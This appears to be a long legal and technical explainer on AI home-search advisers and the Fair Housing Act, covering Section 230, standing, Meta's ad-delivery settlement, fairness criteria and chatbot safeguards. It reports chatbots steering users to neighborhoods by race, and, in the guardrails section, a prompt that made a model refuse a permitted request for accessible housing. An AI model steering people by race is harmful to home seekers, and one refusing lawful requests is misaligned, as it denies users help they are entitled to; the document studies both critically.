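Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information that someone else provided, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider. When a chatbot tells a Black family to look on the South Side of Chicago, the developer is at least partly responsible for that sentence, because it trained the model that produced it and no landlord or other user wrote it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* that Section 230 would not protect AI-written text, but the Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting the law.

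A developer could respond that the model only recombines other people's writing at a user's request. This argument is most convincing when a chatbot quotes a web page or copies a listing word for word, and much weaker when the chatbot picks five zip codes and gives its own reasons for them. No appeals court appears to have settled the question.

Many chatbot answers will combine other people's words with text the model generates. If Zillow's app inside ChatGPT displays a landlord's description of an apartment, Section 230 probably protects both companies from liability for the landlord's words. Whether it also covers the choice of which apartments to display is disputed, as it is for any other ranking. Section 230 is least likely to cover a sentence the model adds about who would feel at home in the building.

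### Standing for people who never learn what they missed

People steered by software often do not know they have suffered the injury they must show to have standing to sue. *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (4th Cir. 2025) shows how serious this obstacle can be. Opiotennione, who was 55, was looking for an apartment near Washington, D.C. Several property managers had targeted their Facebook ads at people aged 50 or younger. She sued under local laws because the Fair Housing Act does not prohibit age discrimination.

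All three judges agreed that she lacked standing, for several reasons:

- She had only scrolled through her feed, and had not asked the companies for information or used Facebook's search function.
- The same rental information was on the companies' public websites.
- The companies had also targeted by interests and location, and Facebook's algorithm chose who received the ads among the people targeted. She could not show that she would have seen them if the age limit had not existed.
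- Belonging to the excluded age group was not a personal injury by itself, because millions of people could say the same.

The judges distinguished *Vargas* because Vargas had run a search and seen a friend get different results. On this reasoning, people who ask a chatbot or listing site for homes are in a better position to sue than people who wait for ads, because they have made a request and can compare the response with someone else's. But a home seeker who never makes that comparison may have no case, even if the software treated them differently from another user.

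The third reason is also weaker when the platform is the defendant. A landlord can argue that Facebook's algorithm might have hidden the ad anyway, but Facebook cannot argue that its own algorithm is an outside cause.

State and local courts can be more open to these suits because the federal Constitution's standing rules do not apply to them. In *Equal Rights Center*, the consumer law let a public interest group sue on behalf of a class of consumers, and identifying that class as Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District was enough. A California appeals court also revived a woman's suit over life insurance ads, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Court Rules Meta Advertising Lawsuit Can Continue*. The court held that being deprived of the ads was an actual harm.

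Under *Havens*, fair housing groups can sometimes sue in federal court for harm to their own work. But in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court called *Havens* an unusual case and held that an organization cannot create standing simply by spending money to oppose a policy. A group that audits a chatbot would have a stronger claim to standing if it showed that the chatbot disrupted services the group already provided, such as housing counseling. The federal government does not have to show this kind of harm. HUD opened its Facebook investigation with its own complaint, and the Justice Department can sue over a pattern of discrimination without waiting for an individual victim.

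### Is a chatbot's maker covered by the Fair Housing Act?

The Act does not mention software, but subsection (a), the ban on making a dwelling unavailable, is not limited to owners, landlords or brokers. The Justice Department applied it to Meta, which neither owned nor brokered the homes advertised on its platforms. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* (2023), a federal court in Massachusetts let disparate-impact claims under the Act proceed against a company whose software scored rental applicants. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

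A chatbot developer is further from the transaction than SafeRent. SafeRent's score could lead a landlord to reject an applicant, while a chatbot's suggestion leaves the user free to look elsewhere. The developer would also argue that it offers a general-purpose product and earns nothing from a sale or lease. These arguments are strongest when someone asks a general chatbot what a city's neighborhoods are like. They weaken if the developer promotes the product for finding homes, connects it to live listings or charges companies for referrals.

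Subsection (c), on discriminatory statements, may offer a simpler claim. Courts ask how an ordinary reader would understand the words. If a chatbot tells a renter that a building would suit her better because its residents share her race, the statement itself could violate the Act. A bare list of zip codes would be harder to challenge this way, even if a test showed that the list changed with the user's race.

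### Developer, listing company and agent

Suppose a listing company builds a home-search assistant on another company's language model, and a brokerage gives the assistant to its clients. If the assistant recommends mostly Black areas to a Black client and mostly white areas to a white client with the same budget, more than one company could be liable, because each controls a different part of the process.

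| Party | What it controls | Why it could be liable | Its main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, default behavior and safeguards | The model itself associates race with neighborhoods | It does not provide housing, and others chose this use |
| Listing company | Listings, ranking, filters and instructions to the model | It designed the assistant for home searches | The model caused the difference, or Section 230 covers the listings |
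| Brokerage and licensed agent | Which suggestions the client receives and acts on | They used the suggestions in their own service | They did not know that the suggestions varied by race |

The brokerage and its agent have the clearest duty, because the Act and HUD's steering rules have always applied to them. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a company is liable under the Act for discrimination its agents or employees commit in the course of their work. An agent who passes on a list of homes chosen by race has steered the client in practice, even if the agent did not compile it. If the agent did not know how the software chose the homes, the client might have to rely on a disparate-impact claim. Intent would be much easier to prove if the agent had typed the client's race into the assistant.

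HUD's April 2026 letter on crime and school data also told the state and local agencies it funds not to find discrimination merely because an agent shares that data, according to National Mortgage News' *HUD says sharing crime, school data doesn't violate Fair Housing Act*. This instruction would not protect an assistant that praised an area's schools to white clients but didn't mention them to Black clients.

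To decide between the developer and the listing company, a court would need to know where the difference came from. An expert could send the same requests to the model alone, then to the model with the company's instructions, then to the complete assistant with its listings and filters. If the difference appeared only when the instructions were added, they would be the likely cause. If the model alone produced it, the developer would be more exposed, but the listing company still chose that model and could have tested it. The companies' contract can settle which of them pays, but it cannot take away the client's claim.

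### HUD's withdrawn guidance on digital advertising

HUD gave its fullest account of these duties for online ads in guidance dated April 29, 2024. It advised that both advertisers and ad platforms could violate the Fair Housing Act, and that a platform's delivery algorithm could cause a violation even when the advertiser had chosen a broad audience. It also warned about targeting categories and about tools that look for people similar to existing customers.

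The guidance recommended that platforms handle housing ads through a separate process, remove discriminatory targeting options, test their systems regularly and adopt less discriminatory alternatives. It advised advertisers to identify their housing ads as such, check where their audience lists came from and monitor who saw the ads. It addressed advertising and did not set out rules for chatbots that recommend neighborhoods.

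HUD has withdrawn this guidance document. Its *Notice of the Withdrawal of FHEO Guidance Documents* (2025) took effect that September, and HUD published the withdrawal of this and seven other documents in the Federal Register on April 6, 2026, according to NLIHC (2026). HUD said there that nobody should rely on the documents, which it had removed from its website. It may reissue guidance it finds necessary, as NAHRO's *HUD Withdraws Eight Fair Housing Notices* (2026) reports.

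The guidance was never binding, so ignoring it was not in itself illegal. Its withdrawal removes HUD's practical advice but does not change 24 CFR 100.75, the advertising regulation that both HUD and the Justice Department cited against Facebook.

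## Meta's system for evening out who sees housing ads

In January 2023, Meta began using a system that adjusts its bids on U.S. housing ads so that the sex and estimated race of each ad's viewers more closely match those of the people the ad targeted. Meta built the Variance Reduction System to settle the Justice Department's 2022 lawsuit over ad targeting and delivery. Meta met its targets in all five published compliance reports. An independent test in 2025 found that racial skew fell sharply when the system was on, but that the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026, and Meta does not appear to have confirmed whether the system still runs.

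### What the settlement required

The Justice Department's agreement with Meta covered ads for homes, mortgages, homeowner's insurance and appraisals on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. It required Meta to drop Special Ad Audiences by the end of 2022, exclude targeting options that describe or closely relate to a protected trait, and give the government 30 days to object before adding any new option. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, according to the department's case page.

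For ad delivery, the agreement required Meta to build a new system but left the numerical targets to later talks. If the talks had failed, the agreement would have lapsed and both sides could have gone back to court. The two sides agreed on targets, and on January 9, 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the judge that the agreement would run until June 27, 2026. The government dropped the claims in its complaint and promised not to sue over the same allegations during that time.

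Meta had to report its results every four months to an outside reviewer, whose fees it paid. Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consulting firm, and the government agreed. If Guidehouse found that Meta had missed its targets two periods in a row, either side could start a dispute process that might end in court.

### How the system adjusts delivery

In Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the company describes a controller, a piece of software that learns by trial and error when to help an ad win an auction. The process works as follows:

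1. Before launch, Meta trains the controller in a simulation. The controller tries random boosts and earns a reward when they bring an ad's audience closer to the intended mix.
2. When an advertiser publishes a housing ad, Meta estimates the make-up of the eligible audience, meaning the recent users of its services who fit the targeting.
3. The ad runs without correction until users have seen it *k* times. Meta has not published the value of *k*.
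4. Meta counts those views by age, sex and estimated race, adds random noise to protect privacy, and compares the result with the eligible audience.
5. For the next *k* views, the controller receives the overall gap and a summary of each potential viewer's past behavior. It decides in each auction whether to boost the ad.
6. Meta measures the gap again after every *k* views, and the controller changes its strategy if the gap has not narrowed.

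A boost multiplies the bid in the auction formula:

*Total value = advertiser bid × multiplier × estimated action rate + ad quality score*

In the earlier hypothetical auction, the ad was worth 2.7 cents per view in Group A and 2.5 cents in Group B. A multiplier of 1.1 for Group B would raise its value there to about 2.7 cents, so the ad would win 70% of the auctions in both groups and get 20,000 more views in Group B. If the budget could not cover those extra views, Meta would have to show the ad less often in Group A.

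The real controller cannot boost a racial group directly, because it receives only each person's past behavior, which acts as a proxy.

Short campaigns give the controller few chances to adjust. In Meta's example, where *k* is 15, an ad with 15,000 views allows 1,000 rounds of correction, while an ad with 150 views allows only 10. The goals can also conflict, since showing the ad to a particular person might narrow the racial gap but widen the gap between men and women.

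### Estimating race from a name and an address

Meta takes sex from users' profiles but does not ask for their race. It estimates race with a version of BISG, the surname-and-address method that some outside auditors use. In its standard form, BISG combines two kinds of census data:

*P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)*

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The second is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

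Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black, 55% are white and 5% belong to other groups. A zip code is home to 2 of every 10,000 Black Americans, 0.5 of every 10,000 white Americans and 1 of every 10,000 people in other groups. Multiplying each group's surname percentage by its zip code figure gives 0.80, 0.275 and 0.05, so a resident with that surname has a 71% chance of being Black. Meta assigns a race when the probability passes 50%, so it would count this person as Black. If the Black and white figures for the zip code were switched, the chance would fall to 15% and Meta would count the same person as white.

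The method is therefore more likely to mislabel people who live where few others share their race, such as Black residents of mostly white suburbs. These errors tend to make a real gap between audiences look smaller, as the auditors found with North Carolina voters.

Privacy noise usually has the opposite effect, making the measured gap larger. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) ran invented ad data through Meta's process 30 times and found an average gap of 6.7% with the noise and 5.0% without it. For one ad, the measured gap ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across the 30 runs, although the underlying data never changed. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the two kinds of error offset each other in real ads.

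### How the settlement measures variance

In the settlement, variance means the distance between the make-up of the eligible audience and the make-up of the ad's views. This differs from the usual statistical meaning of the word. For race, Meta uses four groups: white, Black, Hispanic and everyone else. The formula is:

*Variance = ½ Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the ad's views|*

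The result is the smallest share of views that Meta would have to move between groups to make the two match. The numbers for this apartment ad are invented:

| Estimated race | Eligible audience | Views of the ad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 63% | +8 points |
| Black | 25% | 16% | −9 points |
| Hispanic | 12% | 13% | +1 point |
| Other | 8% | 8% | 0 |

Ignoring their signs, the differences add up to 18 points, and half of that gives a variance of 9%. The ad would meet the settlement's 10% threshold but not its 5% threshold.

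A variance of 9% can still mean a large shortfall for a small group. In this example, Black users received 36% fewer views than would match their share of the eligible audience. An ad could pass the 10% threshold without reaching anyone in the "other" group, which makes up only 8% of the audience. That group combines Asian Americans, Native Americans and others, so the measure cannot detect skew among them.

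### Targets and results

The settlement set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads with a variance at or below each threshold, rather than requiring every ad to meet the thresholds. It raised the targets in three stages during 2023. The table shows the targets and the results from three of Guidehouse's reports, all as percentages of ads.

| Ads and threshold | Target, April 2023 | Result, Jan.–April 2023 | Target, Aug. 2023 | Target, Dec. 2023 | Result, Sept.–Dec. 2023 | Result, May–Aug. 2024 |
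|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Over 1,000 views** | | | | | | |
| Sex, 10% | 82.6 | 89.7 | 87.2 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2 | 81.6 | 79.1 | 84.5 | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| Race, 10% | 72.2 | 77.2 | 76.1 | 81.0 | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| Race, 5% | 54.3 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 61.0 | 63.4 | 68.8 |
| **At least 300 views** | | | | | | |
| Sex, 10% | 80.6 | 87.6 | 84.8 | 90.2 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 78.3 | 83.8 | 86.3 |
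| Race, 10% | 69.7 | 75.6 | 74.0 | 80.1 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| Race, 5% | 48.5 | 52.1 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 58.8 | 64.0 |

Guidehouse also confirmed that Meta met the targets from May to August 2023 and from January to April 2024. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no reports on later periods.

Results improved over time, but in mid-2024 about one in seven of the larger ads still had a racial variance above 10%. The table also cannot show how much the system contributed to these results, because it omits the share of ads that would have passed anyway.

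Guidehouse recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied and got the same figures. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals. Guidehouse also used invented data to examine how Meta produced the totals, and the settlement let it ask for more information. But Imana and colleagues point out in their 2025 evaluation that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no data on costs.

Guidehouse's third report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), found a fault in how Meta sampled eligible audiences. Meta aimed for 6,000 users per sample, but in late 2023 about a tenth of samples contained fewer than three-quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse estimated that the fault could not have changed the outcome, although Meta had met one of the racial targets by only 1.2 points. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) for May to August shows that Meta's sampling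 met Meta's own standard in that period.

### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested Meta's Variance Reduction System by running each ad twice and declaring it a housing ad only once, which activates the system. Advertisers must declare real housing ads, so the researchers used six non-housing ads: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The target lists contained 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. The researchers gave the two copies of each ad separate lists so that the copies would not compete for the same users. They repeated each test on three sets of lists, once to measure race and once to measure sex, for 36 pairs in all.

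Without the system, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% without the system in 15 of the 18 pairs that measured sex.

These racial results are strong, but they depend on a baseline that the researchers had to estimate. They used the average make-up of the corrected ads' audiences, 42% Black and 58% white, which makes those ads look close to the baseline almost by definition. As a check, they asked Meta how many people on each list matched real accounts. The matches suggested an audience 43% Black and 57% white, so the estimate was probably about right.

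Declaring an ad as housing may change more than the bids, because Meta has also said that it removes inputs related to protected traits from the models that deliver housing, employment and credit ads. This removal is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because in a further test the housing declaration changed the audience much more than the other two did. The audience for the hair product ad was 60% to 65% Black with no declaration, 55% to 60% Black when the researchers declared it as an employment or credit ad, and 43% to 44% Black when they declared it as housing.

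The same test suggests that Meta applied the system less strictly where the settlement did not require it. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, but their variance stayed above 10%.

### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, the copies declared as housing reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. A likely reason is that the controller gives up some cheap views and bids more for users whom other advertisers also want. Meta keeps the budget the same, so the advertiser reaches fewer people for the same money.

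In four of the six tests of the hair product ad, both groups being compared saw the ad less often when the system was on. Researchers call this leveling down, because the gap narrows without making anyone better off. For a housing ad, it would mean that fewer Black users and fewer white users learned about the apartment.

Imana and colleagues then tried splitting the $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, with a separate campaign for each. In most tests this reached more people in every group than the Variance Reduction System did, at a lower cost. A landlord could not do this, because Meta bars housing advertisers from targeting by race or sex. Meta could split the budget itself, but it would have to estimate each user's race and use that estimate to deliver the ad. Doing so could raise a disparate-treatment claim.

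The cost figures come from small, one-day campaigns for products other than housing, so a large housing campaign might lose more or less reach. The employment and credit test showed only how the audience changed, so the removed inputs could still explain part of the extra cost.

The nonprofit Upturn's *Evaluating Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) presents the study's criticisms of the settlement to legal advocates. Because it is based on the study, it does not add independent evidence.

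Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the study. In its 2023 paper, Meta had written that multipliers do not necessarily change what an advertiser pays, because the price also depends on competing ads. That is true of a single auction, but the study measured the cost of whole campaigns. Meta also warned that advertisers might move to other platforms if only one platform restricted its ads.

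### Gaps in the targets

The settlement measures variance by ad views rather than by the number of people who see the ad. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, Meta could show an ad to 100 men once each and to one woman 100 times, and the variance would be zero. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached in each group instead.

Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, whether it has 1,000 views or a million. Up to 19% of the larger ads may exceed the 10% threshold for race, so Meta could leave its biggest campaigns uncorrected and still comply. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political ads from 2024, because comparable data on housing ads were unavailable. The largest 19% of those ads accounted for 78.9% of all views.

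There is no evidence that Meta did this. In the compliance results, coverage was slightly better among ads with over 1,000 views than among all ads with at least 300. Meta expected its system to work better on ads with more views because it has more chances to correct them. But the published figures do not separate ads with 1,000 views from ads with a million.

### A matched audience can still be segregated

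The system compares an ad's viewers with the people the advertiser targeted, so it does not correct a skewed target audience. If a landlord targets a 15-mile circle in a mostly white area, the eligible audience will be mostly white, and the system will adjust delivery toward that same mix. An uploaded list of past customers can have the same effect. Imana and colleagues used uploaded lists for ads they had declared as housing, so Meta still allowed such lists when they ran their tests.

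Meta raised the opposite concern, that the baseline does not account for real differences in interest, so evening out an audience could displace ads some users would find more useful. The ad audits could not determine how large those differences are.

The thresholds can still allow steering when the target audience is balanced. Suppose two ads promote similar homes, one in a mostly white town and the other in a mostly Black town. Both target the same people, half of them Black and half white. If the first ad's actual audience is 40% Black and the second's is 60% Black, each has a variance of 10% and passes. But the two audiences differ by 20 percentage points, close to the 22-point gap between two of the housing ads in the 2019 audit.

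The system would still reduce a larger gap of this kind. Repeating the government's two-town ad test with the system running would be the most direct way to find out whether it reduces steering, but no one appears to have published such a test.

The targets cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity, so Meta could meet them while showing fewer housing ads to disabled people or families with children. They also measure only who saw an ad. Whether a more even audience leads to less segregated neighborhoods depends on who inquires, who can afford the home and whom the landlord accepts, and no published study has tracked viewers through those steps.

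### Whether the system still runs

The settlement almost certainly expired on June 27, 2026, the end date given in the January 2023 letter to the court. There is no public sign that the parties extended it. After that date, the agreement no longer required Meta to run the system, meet the targets or pay a reviewer. The government's promise not to sue also expired, although a new case based on disparate impact is unlikely under current federal policy.

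Meta may have kept the system voluntarily, just as it voluntarily extended a weaker version to employment and credit ads. Its targeting rules for housing ads were still in place in May 2026, but they govern what advertisers may choose and do not show whether Meta still adjusts who sees the ads. An outside researcher could check by repeating the paired test, which cost $40 per pair of ads.

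## Designing a neighborhood adviser that does not steer

A neighborhood adviser, meaning any software that suggests areas or homes, can show Black and white users different places even if it makes no use of race. A company therefore has to decide what it wants from the adviser before choosing a remedy. Instructions and filters can reduce openly discriminatory answers, but no published test appears to show that any remedy reliably removes racial differences from open-ended neighborhood advice. Removing an input for every user also carries much less legal risk than changing one user's list because of that user's race.

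### Three possible requirements

Suppose the adviser receives a request, *x*, from a user with protected trait *a*. The request includes everything else the adviser knows, such as the user's budget, workplace and past clicks. The company could adopt any of these rules:

- The same-answer rule: changing only the protected trait must not change the answer. Chatbots vary their answers at random, so the rule applies to the probability of each answer: *P(answer | x, a) = P(answer | x, b)* for any two traits *a* and *b*.
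- The equal-exposure rule: different groups must see high-opportunity areas equally often. If *E* is the average share of a group's suggestions that fall in those areas, then *E(A) = E(B)*.
- The least-disparity rule: among models that are about equally useful, the company must choose the one with the smallest gap in exposure. If *U* is usefulness and *t* is the loss the company will tolerate, it considers every model with *U ≥ U(current) − t* and picks the one with the smallest difference between *E(A)* and *E(B)*.

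The same-answer rule makes the counterfactual test a design requirement, and an adviser that breaks it is probably treating people differently because of a protected trait. The least-disparity rule resembles the last step of the disparate-impact test. The Fair Housing Act does not require equal exposure, a version of what computer scientists call statistical parity. Guaranteeing parity could look like a racial quota, and *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) notes that the Supreme Court has barred quotas in school admissions.

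The same-answer rule needs an exception for some traits. A user who mentions using a wheelchair should get different housing suggestions from one who doesn't, because the trait changes what the user needs. For race, it is hard to decide what counts as changing "only" the trait, since names and dialect can act as proxies.

### How the requirements conflict

The numbers in this example are invented. An adviser suggests ten rentals to each user based on their budget and past clicks. It has no information about race.

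| User's budget and past clicks | High-opportunity homes among the ten | Share of Group A | Share of Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher budget, mostly clicked in high-opportunity areas | 8 | 45% | 20% |
| Higher budget, mostly clicked elsewhere | 4 | 15% | 20% |
| Lower budget, mostly clicked in high-opportunity areas | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| Lower budget, mostly clicked elsewhere | 2 | 20% | 40% |

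The same-answer rule holds, because two users with the same budget and clicks get the same kind of list whatever their race. But the equal-exposure rule fails:

*Group A: 0.45 × 8 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.20 × 2 = 5.4 homes*

*Group B: 0.20 × 8 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.40 × 2 = 4.0 homes*

The company now tries two other versions. One ignores past clicks and suggests six high-opportunity homes to everyone with a higher budget and three to everyone else. The other puts five high-opportunity homes in every list.

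| Version | Group A | Group B | Gap | Suggestions that meet the user's stated needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.4 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Ignores past clicks | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 79% |
| Five in every list | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 65% |

Ignoring clicks removes more than half of the gap, and budgets account for the rest. Putting five in every list removes the whole gap, but users with lower budgets then see many homes they can't afford. The least-disparity rule selects the version that ignores clicks if the company will accept a 2-point loss of usefulness, and keeps the current version if it will accept no loss.

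Adding high-opportunity homes only to the lists of Group B users would also equalize exposure, but it would break the same-answer rule.

The conflict comes from the housing market as much as from the software. If high-opportunity areas had enough cheap rentals, a list that always included five of these areas could be as useful as the current one, and the adviser could satisfy all three rules at once.

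### Searching for a less discriminatory model

In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that companies should have to look for a less discriminatory model before they use any model for housing, credit or employment. Their argument relies on model multiplicity, the finding that many models can be equally accurate at the same task. Two models may each be right about 80 people out of 100 but wrong about a different 20, so they can select different shares of each demographic group. A company that compares models only on accuracy will not notice this difference.

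For a neighborhood adviser, a search could go as follows:

1. The company defines usefulness, and how much of it it would give up, before it sees any results.
2. Engineers build many versions by varying the inputs, the settings and what the model learns to predict. For example, one version might predict inquiries instead of clicks.
3. They discard versions that are not useful enough.
4. They measure the gap in exposure between groups for each remaining version.
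5. They choose the version with the smallest gap and test it again on users whose data played no part in the search.
6. They record why they stopped searching, and repeat the process when the model or the housing market changes.

The second test matters because, of 100 versions, the one with the smallest gap probably achieved it partly by luck. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) describe an extreme case, a rule that memorizes the right answer for everyone in one dataset and selects everyone in another. It would have perfect accuracy in the first and no disparity in the second, yet be useless for anyone new. They conclude that an alternative should count only if one can reasonably expect it to work on future cases.

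Laufer and colleagues also examine two excuses a company might offer, that accuracy and equal selection rates are incompatible and that nobody can find the least discriminatory model. They prove that the first is true only for models that are already extremely accurate. On the second, they show that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, but that a company with full information about the population could efficiently find one that is almost as good. In a test on census data, the researchers retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples and kept the version with the smallest disparity. On average, this reduced the disparity among new people without making the model less useful.

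Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, address the question of when to stop. In their framework, a company can stop once the expected benefit of one more model is no greater than its cost:

*expected reduction in the gap ≤ cost of one more model / value of reducing the gap by one unit*

Suppose building and testing another version costs $50, and the company values each percentage-point reduction in the gap at $10,000. It can stop when it expects the next version to reduce the gap by no more than 0.005 points. The company cannot know that expected reduction, but it can estimate an upper limit from the versions it has already tried. If it has tried 99 random versions, the next has about a 1 in 100 chance of beating them all. The researchers' method uses this idea to produce a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability,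 such as 95%, which the company could show to a court.

Hays and colleagues tested the method on income, employment and mortgage data. Disparity often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst versions of a model, while accuracy usually differed by less than 5 points. After about 60 versions, each new one reduced disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point. These were small models trained on no more than 3,000 records, and the researchers expect less variation with the larger datasets that companies use.

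None of these experiments involved ranking homes or recommending neighborhoods. Most companies could not afford to retrain a large language model 60 times, but they can cheaply vary the instructions they give the model, the data it retrieves and the rules for ordering results. Hays and colleagues suggest using their stopping method to choose among randomly generated prompts, and a developer could do the same for a housing chatbot.

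### What usefulness means for housing advice

A real search for a less discriminatory model can fail because the parties disagree about what counts as equally good. Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. According to Black and colleagues, the monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants. It then tried every combination of the model's inputs, along with different settings, and found several alternatives with smaller gaps. It treated an alternative as equivalent if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's. Upstart said this approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it.

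Housing advice has an even less certain measure of success. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but a company rarely learns whether someone would have been happy in a neighborhood its adviser never suggested. The company can start by checking whether each suggestion meets the needs the user stated, such as rent, number of bedrooms and commute, without knowing what the user clicked on. It can also check whether the adviser overlooked a home that was better on every count, an error Lo found in many of one model's recommendations. Later evidence, such as completed moves and satisfaction a year later, would be more informative but slower to collect.

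The definition matters legally because each added requirement leaves fewer models that count as equally useful. Black and colleagues therefore want companies to justify how they measure performance. They note that HUD declined in 2013 to require alternatives to be "equally effective," partly because many housing practices are hard to quantify. Hays and colleagues point out that HUD wrote in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs," but wrote in 2023 that some added cost would not rule out an alternative.

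### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the chatbot's instructions telling it not to be biased. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, using mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's race and credit score. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval less often for Black applicants than for white applicants, and the interest rates it suggested for Black applicants were 0.35 percentage points higher on average. When the researchers told it to "use no bias," the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell to 0.14 points.

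The result is encouraging, but a loan decision is much simpler than neighborhood advice because the model had each applicant's finances and only two things to decide. The audit of seven chatbots tested a different instruction, to work out the buyer's priorities first, and its effects varied across groups and cities. A company would have to test its own instruction on its own product.

Instructions can also make a chatbot too cautious. Zillow's *Navigating Fair Housing Guardrails in LLMs* (2024) describes a prompt that told a model to refuse queries that mentioned protected traits. The model refused a request for racially defined neighborhoods, as intended, but it also refused someone looking for a home with accessible features. Such a prompt would deny disabled users help that the law allows.

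### Filters and Zillow's classifier

Zillow also considered a stop list, which blocks any message that contains a listed word or phrase. Such a list is reliable but can't account for context. If it included "Indian," it would block questions about the city of Indian Wells, California.

Zillow therefore built its Fair Housing Classifier, a small language model that labels text as compliant or noncompliant, and released it for others to use. Bagalkotkar, Karmakar and colleagues trained it on about 75,000 examples, following guidelines they developed with legal experts (*FairHome*, 2024). They compared it with other methods on 100 real estate queries. In the table, precision is the share of flagged queries that were truly noncompliant, and recall is the share of noncompliant queries the method caught.

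| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| List of blocked phrases | 100% | 30% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-4 with examples | 81% | 60% |
| Mistral Large with examples | 91% | 78% |
| Zillow's classifier | 100% | 84% |

The classifier did best but still missed about one violation in six. Because the test was small, its true recall could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%, assuming about half of the queries were violations, as the reported figures suggest. The classifier also had the advantage of learning from thousands of examples that followed Zillow's own guidelines, while the general models saw a few at most. Newer models might do better.

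In its app inside ChatGPT, Zillow runs every neighborhood description through the classifier and removes any that the classifier flags. It also sends ChatGPT fair housing guidance with each request and checks the information ChatGPT passes back. Staff maintain a set of test queries and have reviewed hundreds of conversations likely to produce a violation. In testimony to a House committee, Zillow (2025) said that 15 real estate platforms, universities and other groups were using the classifier. None of these accounts covers whether users of different races get different neighborhoods.

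A filter of this kind could not detect that difference, because it checks one piece of text at a time. If a chatbot gives a Black family and a white family different zip codes, neither list contains a discriminatory word, and only comparing the two answers reveals the steering. Filters are useful against offensive requests and remarks about who belongs in an area, but they cannot replace paired tests.

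### Limiting memory and widening the list

A company can limit what the adviser remembers, for example by keeping the user's budget, workplace and number of bedrooms but discarding their name, current address and browsing history. In *The Fair Housing Question*, Larsen (2026) reports that Michael Akinwumi, who co-wrote the seven-model audit, said of racial steering in a webinar that "the more you tell the system, the worse it becomes." His claim is stronger than the audit's mixed results support, and no one appears to have tested how limiting memory affects neighborhood advice.

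Deleting information also makes users repeat themselves, and it can remove details that are useful even though they act as proxies. An adviser can't estimate a commute without knowing where the user works. A sensible compromise is to use such a detail only for the purpose the user gave it for.

The adviser could also diversify its list by reserving some spots for areas that meet the user's needs but lie outside their usual searches. It can do this for everyone without knowing anyone's race. The company would also learn how people respond to areas its model would otherwise have hidden, and could use those responses to correct mistaken predictions. No trial appears to have measured whether diversified lists reduce steering, and a careless version could fill the list with homes that users don't want or can't afford.

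### Using a fixed set of criteria

An adviser that applies the same measurable criteria to everyone has less room to make assumptions about a user. The language model would turn the user's request into search criteria, such as three bedrooms, rent below $2,400 and a commute under 40 minutes. Once the user confirmed them, ordinary database software that has no access to the rest of the conversation would find and rank the homes.

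The indirect evidence for this design is fairly good. Requests about budget and commuting time produced little steering in most cities in the seven-model audit, and renters' names hardly affected the choices from Lo's fixed list. But neither experiment compared the same model with and without fixed criteria. The design can also fail at the first step, if the model translates "a nice area" into different criteria for different people. Showing users the criteria makes this error easier to notice.

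Fixed criteria help most with the same-answer rule. They do not guarantee equal exposure, since budgets and workplaces can still differ by group.

### Testing each city before release

Samad and colleagues argue that developers cannot assume that results from one housing market apply to another, because steering depends on what a model has learned about each place. A company that tested its adviser only in Chicago, for example, could miss the different pattern in Houston.

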